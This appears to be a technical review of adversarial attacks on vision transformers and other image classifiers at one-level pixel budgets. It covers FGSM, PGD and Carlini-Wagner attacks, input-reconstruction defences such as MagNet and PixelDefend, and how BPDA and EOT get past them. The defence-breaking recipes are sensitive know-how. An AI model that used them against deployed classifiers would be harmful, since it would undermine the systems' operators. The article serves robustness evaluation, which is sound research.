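# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers to one-level pixel changes, and defences that reconstruct the image

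## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what a change of one level in 255 is

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and relating the patches to one another. It relates them through attention, a set of weights computed for each image that determine how much each patch draws on every other. Google researchers introduced the design in 2020. Vision transformers and the older convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, are now the two standard families of image classifier.

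Like other neural classifiers, vision transformers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model get them wrong. A digital photograph usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is one level. An attacker who can raise or lower each value by one level can make a model mislabel a photograph that looks unchanged to a person. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training models on altered images, and by cleaning or rebuilding images before the classifier receives them. The hard part is determining whether these defences still work against an attacker who knows about them. Understanding these attacks and defences requires knowing how the model processes colour values and how large one level is.

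### From pixels to label

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from machine translation, to images with as few changes as they could. Their smallest model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels is called ViT-B/16 ("B" for Base). It has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained it at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels and by default fine-tuned it at 384 × 384. The figures below are for 224 × 224.

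At that size the image divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 768 values. The model lays these out in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix **E** to get another 768 numbers, the patch embedding. (The two counts match by coincidence in the Base model. The Large model maps the same 768 values to 1,024 numbers.) Each column of **E** is a filter with one weight for every colour value in the patch, and its output is the weighted sum of those values. This step is purely linear, with no threshold or curve.

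To the 196 patch embeddings the model adds a 197th vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), which starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches on the way through. It also adds a learned position embedding to each vector, since without one the network would have no record of where a patch came from. In the notation of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the input to the first layer is

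$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_p^1 E;\; x_p^2 E;\; \dots;\; x_p^{196} E] + E_{pos}$$

where $x_p^i$ is the $i$-th patch as a row of 768 values.

Each of the 12 layers then has two parts. In the attention part, the model computes three shorter vectors from each of the 197 vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key gives a score, and the scores decide how much of the other patch's value flows in. The formula is

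$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A v$$

with $D_h$ the length of a query or key, here 64. The softmax turns a row of scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights that add up to one, by replacing each score with its exponential and dividing by the sum:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The division by $\sqrt{D_h}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and when the scores are large, the softmax output barely changes as they change. The table $A$, with 197 rows and 197 columns, is called the attention map. Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs 12 such operations ("heads") in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. With 12 layers, the model produces 144 attention maps per image.

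The other half of the layer is a small two-step network, the MLP block, which treats each of the 197 vectors separately: it widens the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, bends each number through a smooth curve (the GELU function), and narrows the result to 768 again. Roughly two thirds of a layer's parameters sit here, not in the attention. Before each half the model rescales every vector to a standard spread (layer normalisation), and after each half it adds the half's input back to its output:

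$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is multi-head attention and LN is layer normalisation. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so a disturbance in the patch embedding has a direct route to the last layer, whatever the attention and MLP blocks do with it.

After the twelfth layer, the model keeps only the CLS vector, normalises it and passes it through a final linear layer, the classifier head. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the head produces a score for each class and the model predicts the one with the highest score.

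Convolutional networks are built to treat neighbouring pixels as related. Vision transformers have almost none of this built in and must learn spatial relations from data. This is why Dosovitskiy and colleagues found them weaker than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet alone, but as good or better after training on far larger collections. They also measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image. A change to a corner patch can therefore affect every other patch, and the CLS token, within the first layer.

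### The size of one level

An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. The model receives an altered image $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the alteration, or perturbation. Research papers nearly always rescale the values from 0–255 to 0–1, so one level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039.

Two measures of the size of a perturbation dominate the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length:

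$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The attacker's budget, ε, is the maximum allowed value of one of these norms. Here the norm is L∞ unless stated otherwise, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each of the 150,528 values independently by at most one level. If every value changes by one full level, the L2 norm of the change is √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

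Engineers who compress images use another yardstick, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible value with the average squared error:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

When every value is off by one level, the mean squared error (MSE) is 1 and the peak signal-to-noise ratio is 20 log₁₀ 255 ≈ 48.1 decibels. Ordinary lossy compression of 8-bit images gives about 30 to 50 decibels, so by this measure, changing every value by one level degrades an image no more than saving it at a high quality setting. Published tests often use changes of four or eight levels, which the table compares with one level.

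| Budget | Share of the full range | PSNR if every value moves by the whole budget | L2 norm at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.39% | 48.1 dB | 1.52 |
| 4/255 | 1.57% | 36.1 dB | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 3.14% | 30.1 dB | 12.17 |

Any perturbation within one level has an L2 norm of at most 1.52, so a model that withstands every change up to that norm also withstands every one-level change. The converse does not hold, because a perturbation within that norm can change individual colour values by far more than one level. For example, changing two colour values from 0 to 255 and leaving the rest unchanged gives a norm of √2 ≈ 1.41. A model that withstands changes only up to a norm of 0.5 may still fail on some one-level change, because changing every value by one level gives a norm about three times as large.

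Some papers give ε on yet another scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with an ε of .007. This was a change of one level, because they measured ε after GoogLeNet's own conversion of the image, which makes one level of an 8-bit image about .007. On the 0–1 scale, .007 would be nearly two levels.

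If the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary 8-bit file, a budget of one level means each value can only go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. An attack that runs in floating-point arithmetic may produce changes that are fractions of a level, and rounding can then shift a value by up to half a level, which is half the budget. Rounding can therefore make the attack fail once the image is saved, though it matters little when the budget is eight levels.

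People can practically never see a change of one level in an ordinary photograph, though they can under some conditions. Girod (2013), in *Point Operations*, puts the threshold for noticing a difference in brightness at 1 to 2 percent of the luminance, and one level is a much larger share of a dark value than of a bright one. Tyler, Chan and colleagues (1992), in *Bit stealing*, built a method for producing finer steps of grey on a monitor because single steps on a standard 8-bit display are often easy to detect. That finding applies to controlled displays with smooth fields and clean edges. A perturbation that alternates up and down from pixel to pixel is much harder to see against the grain and texture of a photograph.

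### Why so small a change can matter

Each output of the patch embedding is a weighted sum of 768 colour values. In a simplified filter, all the weights have the same magnitude $m$ and differ only in sign. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by one level and lowers every value with a negative weight by one level, all 768 contributions add up and the output rises by $768\,m/255$. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel. The average shift is then zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{768}\,m/255$, which is smaller than the attacker's shift by a factor of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. Both perturbations change every colour value by exactly one level and would look like equally faint noise.

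Scaling the filter to length 1 gives $m = 1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The random perturbation then typically moves the output by 0.004, and the aligned one by 0.109.

Suppose the 768 filters are at right angles to one another and all have length 1. Any perturbation that moves every value in the patch by one level then changes the embedding by the same total length, 0.109, and its signs determine only the direction of the change. Random signs spread the change over all 768 outputs, while signs aligned with one filter concentrate it in that filter's output. No single perturbation can align with every filter, so an attacker has to choose which outputs to move. Real filters are less regular, and with unequal weights the ratio of the aligned change to the random one falls below 27.7 (it would be about 22 for weights drawn from a bell curve). Alignment gains little for a filter that depends on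 only a handful of pixels.

This argument largely follows Goodfellow and colleagues, who considered a linear model with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. Changing each input value by at most ε can move the model's output by ε$mn$, so the effect grows with the number of values even though the limit on each change stays fixed. They likened this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when much stronger signals are present. They also pointed out that a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of the image file, since storage discards such changes. One level is equal to that precision, so it is the smallest change a file can store.

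For a linear classifier one can work out how much budget an attacker needs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats a model that answers according to the sign of $w^{\top}x$. To cross the boundary the attacker must cancel $w^{\top}x$, and the cheapest way under an L∞ limit is to move every value by slightly more than

$$\frac{|w^{\top}x|}{\|w\|_1}$$

against the sign of its weight, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. With many inputs this sum is large, and the required step can be small even for an image that the model classifies with some margin. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. Their budget there was 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, though, about 64 levels, on images that are nearly pure black and white. One level would have moved the same model's output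 only a sixty-fourth as far. The result confirms the mechanism and gives no support to the idea that one level suffices.

If a whole network behaves nearly linearly close to the image, the same arithmetic applies to all 150,528 values together, and aligned changes can have up to √150,528 ≈ 388 times the effect of random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were close enough to linear for this to be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against that. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can count the linear pieces along a straight line away from an image. Lines in adversarial directions crossed significantly more boundaries between pieces than lines in random directions. The linear explanation also requires the original and altered images to lie on the same piece, and they did not. These results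 weaken the explanation for whole networks, but the attack can still work even if the explanation is wrong. They also don't apply to the first step of a vision transformer, the patch embedding, which is exactly linear. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues attacked vision transformers with changes of exactly one level. They suspect that this single large linear layer affects the outcome of the simplest gradient attacks.

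Attention can amplify small shifts in a way that a weighted sum cannot. For example, in one row of an attention map with only three patches, the scores before the softmax might be 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. If the first score falls by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.2, the weights become 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11. If one coordinate of the value vectors is +1 for the first patch, −1 for the second and 0 for the third, the output in that coordinate changes from +0.09 to −0.09.

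The ratio of two weights equals the exponential of the difference between their scores. Here the difference changed by 0.4, so the ratio changed by a factor of $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$. The effect on the weights themselves depends on how close the scores are. With scores of 6, 1 and 0, the first patch has a weight of 0.991, and lowering its score by 0.2 while raising the second by 0.2 reduces that weight only to 0.987.

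These scores are invented to illustrate the mechanism. They do not show how often a trained model has rows as close as the first one, or whether one-level pixel changes can move a score by 0.2. The model divides the dot product by √64 = 8, so moving a score by 0.2 would require the dot product to change by 1.6. Researchers have had to measure attention inside trained models to find out what really happens to it.

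### What counts as an attack, and as surviving one

An evaluation of robustness starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on one because without it nobody can test a claim that a defence works. As for what the attacker wants, an untargeted attack aims at any wrong label and a targeted attack at a particular one. What the attacker can do is the matter of the budget. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) has the usual condition for success in compact form. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$ that gives a score to each class $k$, the attacker needs a δ with

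$$\arg\max_k\, [f(x+\delta)]_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

where $p$ is 2 or ∞ and $d$ is the number of colour values. The last condition keeps the result a valid image: a value that already stands at 255 can only go down.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can test every perturbation, because even with only three options per value, a 224 × 224 image has up to 3^150,528 one-level neighbours, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still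 classifies correctly. If a model gets 850 of 1,000 images right and an attack breaks 600 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 25%, and a better attack might lower that figure. Methods that prove a guarantee instead give a lower bound, which is often far below the true robust accuracy. Nearly all published "robust accuracies" are upper bounds from attacks, and a weak attack can give a figure well above the true one.

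Croce and colleagues rank ImageNet models at 4/255, and models for smaller pictures at 8/255. Every one-level perturbation also lies within a four-level budget, so a model's true robust accuracy at 1/255 cannot be lower than at 4/255. But the measured accuracy at 4/255 may be too high, so it is good evidence about one level only when the attack was strong. If an attack breaks a model at four levels, that does not show whether one level would have been enough.

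The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which they know little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. A white-box attacker is assumed to know about any defence too, and an attack computed against the model and defence together is called an adaptive attack. In a transfer attack, which is a black-box method, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, to which they have full access, and hopes that it also fools the target.

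The white-box assumption deliberately favours the attacker. Carlini and colleagues borrow it from cryptography, where a system must stay secure even if its design is public. A white-box attacker can submit any input that a black-box attacker can, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold. When a transfer attack succeeds where a white-box attack failed, as sometimes happens, the white-box attack was a poor one. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients that the attack follows unreliable without removing the inputs that the model misclassifies.

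Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on a norm are a crude model of real attackers. The attacker has to control the exact numbers that reach the model, which is a strong assumption when the change is only one level. It fits someone who uploads a file, but hardly fits someone who holds a printed picture up to a camera. Carlini and colleagues still defend testing under such tight limits, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic ones.

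## 2013 to 2020: gradient attacks and the first defences that cleaned the image

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the nearest image to which the network would give a chosen wrong label. They named the results adversarial examples. On ImageNet these images looked identical to the originals. Random changes seldom produce one, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts, so Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as

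$$\min_{x'} \; c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_t(x') \qquad \text{with } x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, and the loss is small when the network gives $x'$ the target label $t$. The first term keeps $x'$ near the original, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of that term relative to the loss. Szegedy and colleagues solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, trying successive values of $c$ until they found the closest image that the network labelled $t$. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the method as too slow to make an adversarial version of every image in a large training set. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image computed against one network often fooled another with a different architecture or training data, a property that transfer attacks depend on.

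### Following the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the long search with a single step. Training a network means pushing down a loss $J$, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how $J$ depends on the weights $\theta$, can just as easily compute how it depends on each colour value of the image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the signs of those numbers:

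$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network once and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker then adds ε to each value with a positive gradient, subtracts ε from each value with a negative gradient, and moves any result outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values, no other change of at most ε per value could raise it more.

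In the GoogLeNet example described above, the network gave a photograph of a panda a 57.7% probability of being "panda" before the one-level change, and a 99.3% probability of being "gibbon" after it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints these figures. Attacks on whole test sets made much larger changes to each image. On handwritten digits, FGSM changed pixels by up to about 64 levels and fooled an ordinary network on 89.4% of images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the network on both FGSM and clean images, which reduced its error on FGSM images to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size only reduced the error to 86.2%.

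Because real networks are not linear, a gradient measured at the original image can point the wrong way by the end of a large step. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

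$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$L$ is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the result back within the budget. For an L∞ budget, Π moves any colour value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from a random point within the budget. They also recast adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss over all allowed perturbations and training adjusts the weights to minimise that maximum.

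PGD increases the loss step by step, so it could get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is still low. To check, Mădry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from two datasets. It reached many different local maxima, all with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other such attacks.

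They tested the conjecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, with a budget of eight levels. Their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same each time, so accuracy was about ten points higher under FGSM than under twenty steps of PGD only because a single step is a weaker attack. Networks trained on FGSM images at large budgets had no resistance to PGD, because they had learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

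Mądry and colleagues note that when the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD. A budget of one level is small, so even FGSM's single step could be a serious attack on an undefended network.

### The smallest change that works

PGD takes a fixed budget and tries to cause an error within it. Carlini and Wagner went back to the earlier problem of finding the smallest change that produces a given label, and solved it much better. They improved the loss first. In place of probabilities they used the logits $Z$, the scores that the network computes just before the softmax:

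$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the target $t$. The attack has succeeded once this difference falls below zero. With κ = 0, the optimiser then cannot lower $f$ any further and only makes the change smaller. With a larger κ, it keeps lowering $f$ until the target leads by κ, which produces images that transfer better to other models.

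A second trick keeps every value between 0 and 1. The attacker optimises over unrestricted numbers $w$ and sets $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which cannot leave that range. The L2 attack then minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

by gradient descent and finds a good $c$ by binary search. In their comparison of loss functions Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 descent steps each. For L∞ they needed another formula, because penalising only the largest change makes the optimiser shuttle between two values that are almost equally large. They penalised every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by a tenth each time all changes fitted beneath it.

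Carlini and Wagner's main target was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. Earlier attacks had failed because the distilled network's logits were so large that the gradient of its probabilities rounded to zero. Computing the attack from the logits avoids this problem. The Carlini–Wagner attack remained a common benchmark, and in 2025 *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still describes it as a stronger one than FGSM.

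### Rounding to whole levels

An attack computed in fractions of a level may fail once the attacker saves the image in 8 bits. For example, PGD might start from a colour value of 120, with a budget of one level and steps of a quarter of a level. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value reaches 119 or 121 and stays there, so saving the file doesn't change it. If the sign keeps flipping, the value may finish at 120.25, which the file stores as 120. Rounding cannot push the change beyond the budget, since 119 and 121 are whole numbers. Rounding doesn't affect FGSM at this budget, because FGSM moves every value with a nonzero gradient by exactly one level.

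Carlini and Wagner noticed that earlier work had mostly ignored the rounding of pixel values to whole levels. Rounding hardly affected attacks that changed values by a tenth of the full range, but it could weaken theirs, which made smaller changes. They optimised each attack in real numbers, rounded every value, and, if this weakened the attack, repaired it with a greedy search that changed one value at a time. The search never failed, and all their success rates are for rounded images.

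This makes their ImageNet result unusually relevant to one-level changes. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended convolutional network, on 1,000 images that it classified correctly. Counting any wrong label as a success, they succeeded on every image with an average L∞ change of 0.004, and one level is 0.0039. If they measured that average after rounding pixels to whole levels, every image needed a change of at least one level, and at least 85% needed exactly one, even if the average was at the top of the range that rounds to 0.004. FGSM and its iterated form also succeeded on every image with an average change of 0.004, using the smallest budget that worked for each image.

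The same paper's measurements show that a change of one level was enough to produce some wrong label on nearly every image, but they do not support its stronger claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any desired label. For a randomly chosen target label, the average change was 0.006, or about one and a half levels, and for the hardest targets it was 0.01, or about two and a half. Flipping the lowest bit is also more restrictive than a budget of one level, because it can only raise an even value and lower an odd one.

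### Defences that cleaned the image

If a faint added pattern causes the error, an obvious defence is to remove the pattern before the classifier receives the image. The defender replaces the classifier $f(x)$ with $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans or rebuilds the image and leaves an unattacked image almost unchanged. The classifier needs no retraining. The early versions of this defence all protected convolutional networks.

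In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to turn adversarial images back into the originals. It removed much of the adversarial noise. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, they found new adversarial examples with even smaller changes than before. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the same year that this work was among the first steps towards resistant models, but that no model had yet resisted attacks while keeping top accuracy on clean images.

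Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) trained autoencoders to reproduce normal images, and used no adversarial images, so that the defence would not depend on any particular attack. A detector compared each input with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it and rejected the input if the difference exceeded a threshold. A reformer then replaced each accepted image with its reconstruction, which was meant to move slightly perturbed images back towards normal ones. The defender trained several reformers and picked one at random, to make it harder for an attacker to predict which would be used. Meng and Chen claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but does not know the autoencoders' weights.

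PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues (2018), used a PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is by predicting one pixel after another. Song and colleagues reasoned that adversarial images are improbable under such a model, so their defence rebuilt each image pixel by pixel, choosing probable values within a fixed distance of the input. They claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained classifier when the attack could change pixel values by up to eight levels. Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues (2018), applied a similar idea with a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a short random vector into an image. For each input, the defence searched for the vector that generated the closest image to it and gave that image to the classifier.

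Fangzhou Liao and colleagues argued against judging a denoiser by pixel error, because leftover noise that looks negligible can grow from layer to layer inside the classifier. They trained their high-level guided denoiser to make the outputs of the classifier's later layers match for the original image and the denoised one. It won the defence contest at the NIPS conference in 2017. The following year, Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

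MagNet fell within months of its publication. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted its restriction that the attacker does not know the autoencoders' weights, and trained 32 autoencoders of their own. They then looked for small changes that fooled the classifier behind all 32 reformers and also stayed under the threshold of all 32 detectors:

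$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell_{\text{class}}\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

$R_j$ is the $j$-th reformer, $D_j$ is the $j$-th detector's reading and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. The middle term is the margin loss from their earlier attack. They made their own copies of the detectors stricter than MagNet's, so that an image that passed the copies would probably pass the originals. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. MagNet did make the attack somewhat harder, raising the average L2 change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.30 to 0.45.

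These changes are larger than they look when measured in levels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so moving every one by a full level gives an L2 norm of 0.22. The average attack on MagNet had twice that norm, and even the attack on the undefended classifier exceeded 0.22. Carlini and Wagner were aiming for a randomly chosen label, which takes a larger change than causing any error. Their result refutes MagNet's claim but doesn't show how well MagNet would resist one-level changes.

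They also broke APE-GAN, a cleaning network trained on FGSM images. The attacked images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before APE-GAN processed them and 5.8 afterwards. The attack had found inputs that APE-GAN moved further from the originals, and faint lines in them came out stronger. This was possible because a cleaning network is itself a neural network, with weights that an attacker can exploit.

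### Gradient masking, and how to get past it

Some cleaning steps only mask the gradients. Suppose a defence keeps only the top three of the eight bits of each colour value, which sorts the 256 levels into eight bins of 32. A one-level change then disappears unless the value is next to the edge of a bin, as two in every 32 levels are. If an image's values are evenly spread, an attacker can still push about 6% of them over an edge, and each of those changes by 32 levels instead of one.

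An ordinary gradient attack would never find those values. The output of this rounding step is a staircase, flat except at the jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defended model looks robust because the attack has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this kind of effect.

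They sorted the causes into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a rounding step or a numerical fault. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as PixelDefend's pixel-by-pixel decoding. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still uses the same division.

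Against shattered gradients they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, so the classifier receives exactly what it would in use. On the way back, the attacker replaces the unusable step with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. A cleaning step changes most images very little, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that it did nothing:

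$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the uncleaned one. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors average out well enough. The forward pass has to go through the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass as well, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend.

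Random defences need expectation over transformation (EOT). If a defence resizes or shifts each image at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore samples several transformations $t$ and averages:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) produces a perturbation that works for most of the random choices, without the attacker having to predict them. Ten samples per step were enough against a defence that switches off neurons at random. Another defence resizes and pads the image at random. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero.

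| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under BPDA, EOT or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% of images first classified correctly | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding (each colour value as a row of on–off digits) with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80% | 30% |
| The strongest of five image transformations | ImageNet, L2 budget | over 60% | 0% |

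The first three tests used eight levels, so they don't settle what happens at one level. The test in the last row used a budget closer to that. Chuan Guo and colleagues had tried cropping, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, along with two ways of rebuilding the image. One deleted random pixels and filled them in smoothly, and the other replaced small patches with similar patches from clean pictures. Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five defences, and even the strongest kept no accuracy at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. They give that budget inconsistently, as an average change (root mean square) of 0.05 per colour value in one place and 0.005 in another. The second figure, about 1.3 levels, fits the relative size of 1% they also give, since colour values in a photograph average around half the full range. The limit applied only to the average, so single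 values could change by more, whereas a one-level budget holds every value, and therefore the average, to at most one level.

These experiments are also relevant to file compression, because JPEG was one of the five. JPEG splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. In the standard's example table for brightness, the steps range from 10 to 121. Random changes of one level shift each strength by only about 1, and rounding removes nearly all of them. An attacker who arranges all 64 changes to match one coarse pattern can shift its strength by as much as 8, which is often enough to change the rounded value. An attack computed without accounting for JPEG may well fail once the picture is compressed, but one that includes the compression through BPDA has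 a real chance of working. Athalye and colleagues showed that such attacks work, but did not test whether they work when limited to changes of one level.

Defense-GAN resisted attack best, though in principle it offered no protection. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that its generator could produce, and a perfect search for the closest generated image would have returned them unchanged. The actual search often returned a different image, which spoiled the attack, so a better search may weaken the defence. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of handwritten digits, leaving an accuracy of 55%. The designers had made no claim for anything harder.

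Adversarial training does not clean the image, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its robustness below the figures that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of gradient masking that a tester can check for without inventing a new attack. If a model's gradients are not masked, a single-step attack should never beat an iterated one, and a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one. Random sampling should not find adversarial images that gradient attacks miss. A larger perturbation budget should reduce accuracy further, and an unlimited budget should reduce it to zero, because the attacker can then turn every picture into something else. Thermometer encoding failed the black-box check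 in its designers' own results, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack and 67% on adversarial images transferred from another model.

A defence can pass the checks and still fail, so Athalye and colleagues asked designers to include an adaptive attack, computed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of everything except its random draws. If the designers then change the defence, the attack has to start again. A defence that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust, so a test that limits the attacker's computing time does not show robustness. A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them, rather than report a separate average for each attack.

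In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated and that each defence needs an attack tailored to its particular parts.

In the same year Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated as much of the work as they could. They thought that many evaluations failed for a humbler reason, which was that the testers had tuned PGD badly. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

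- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss, and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
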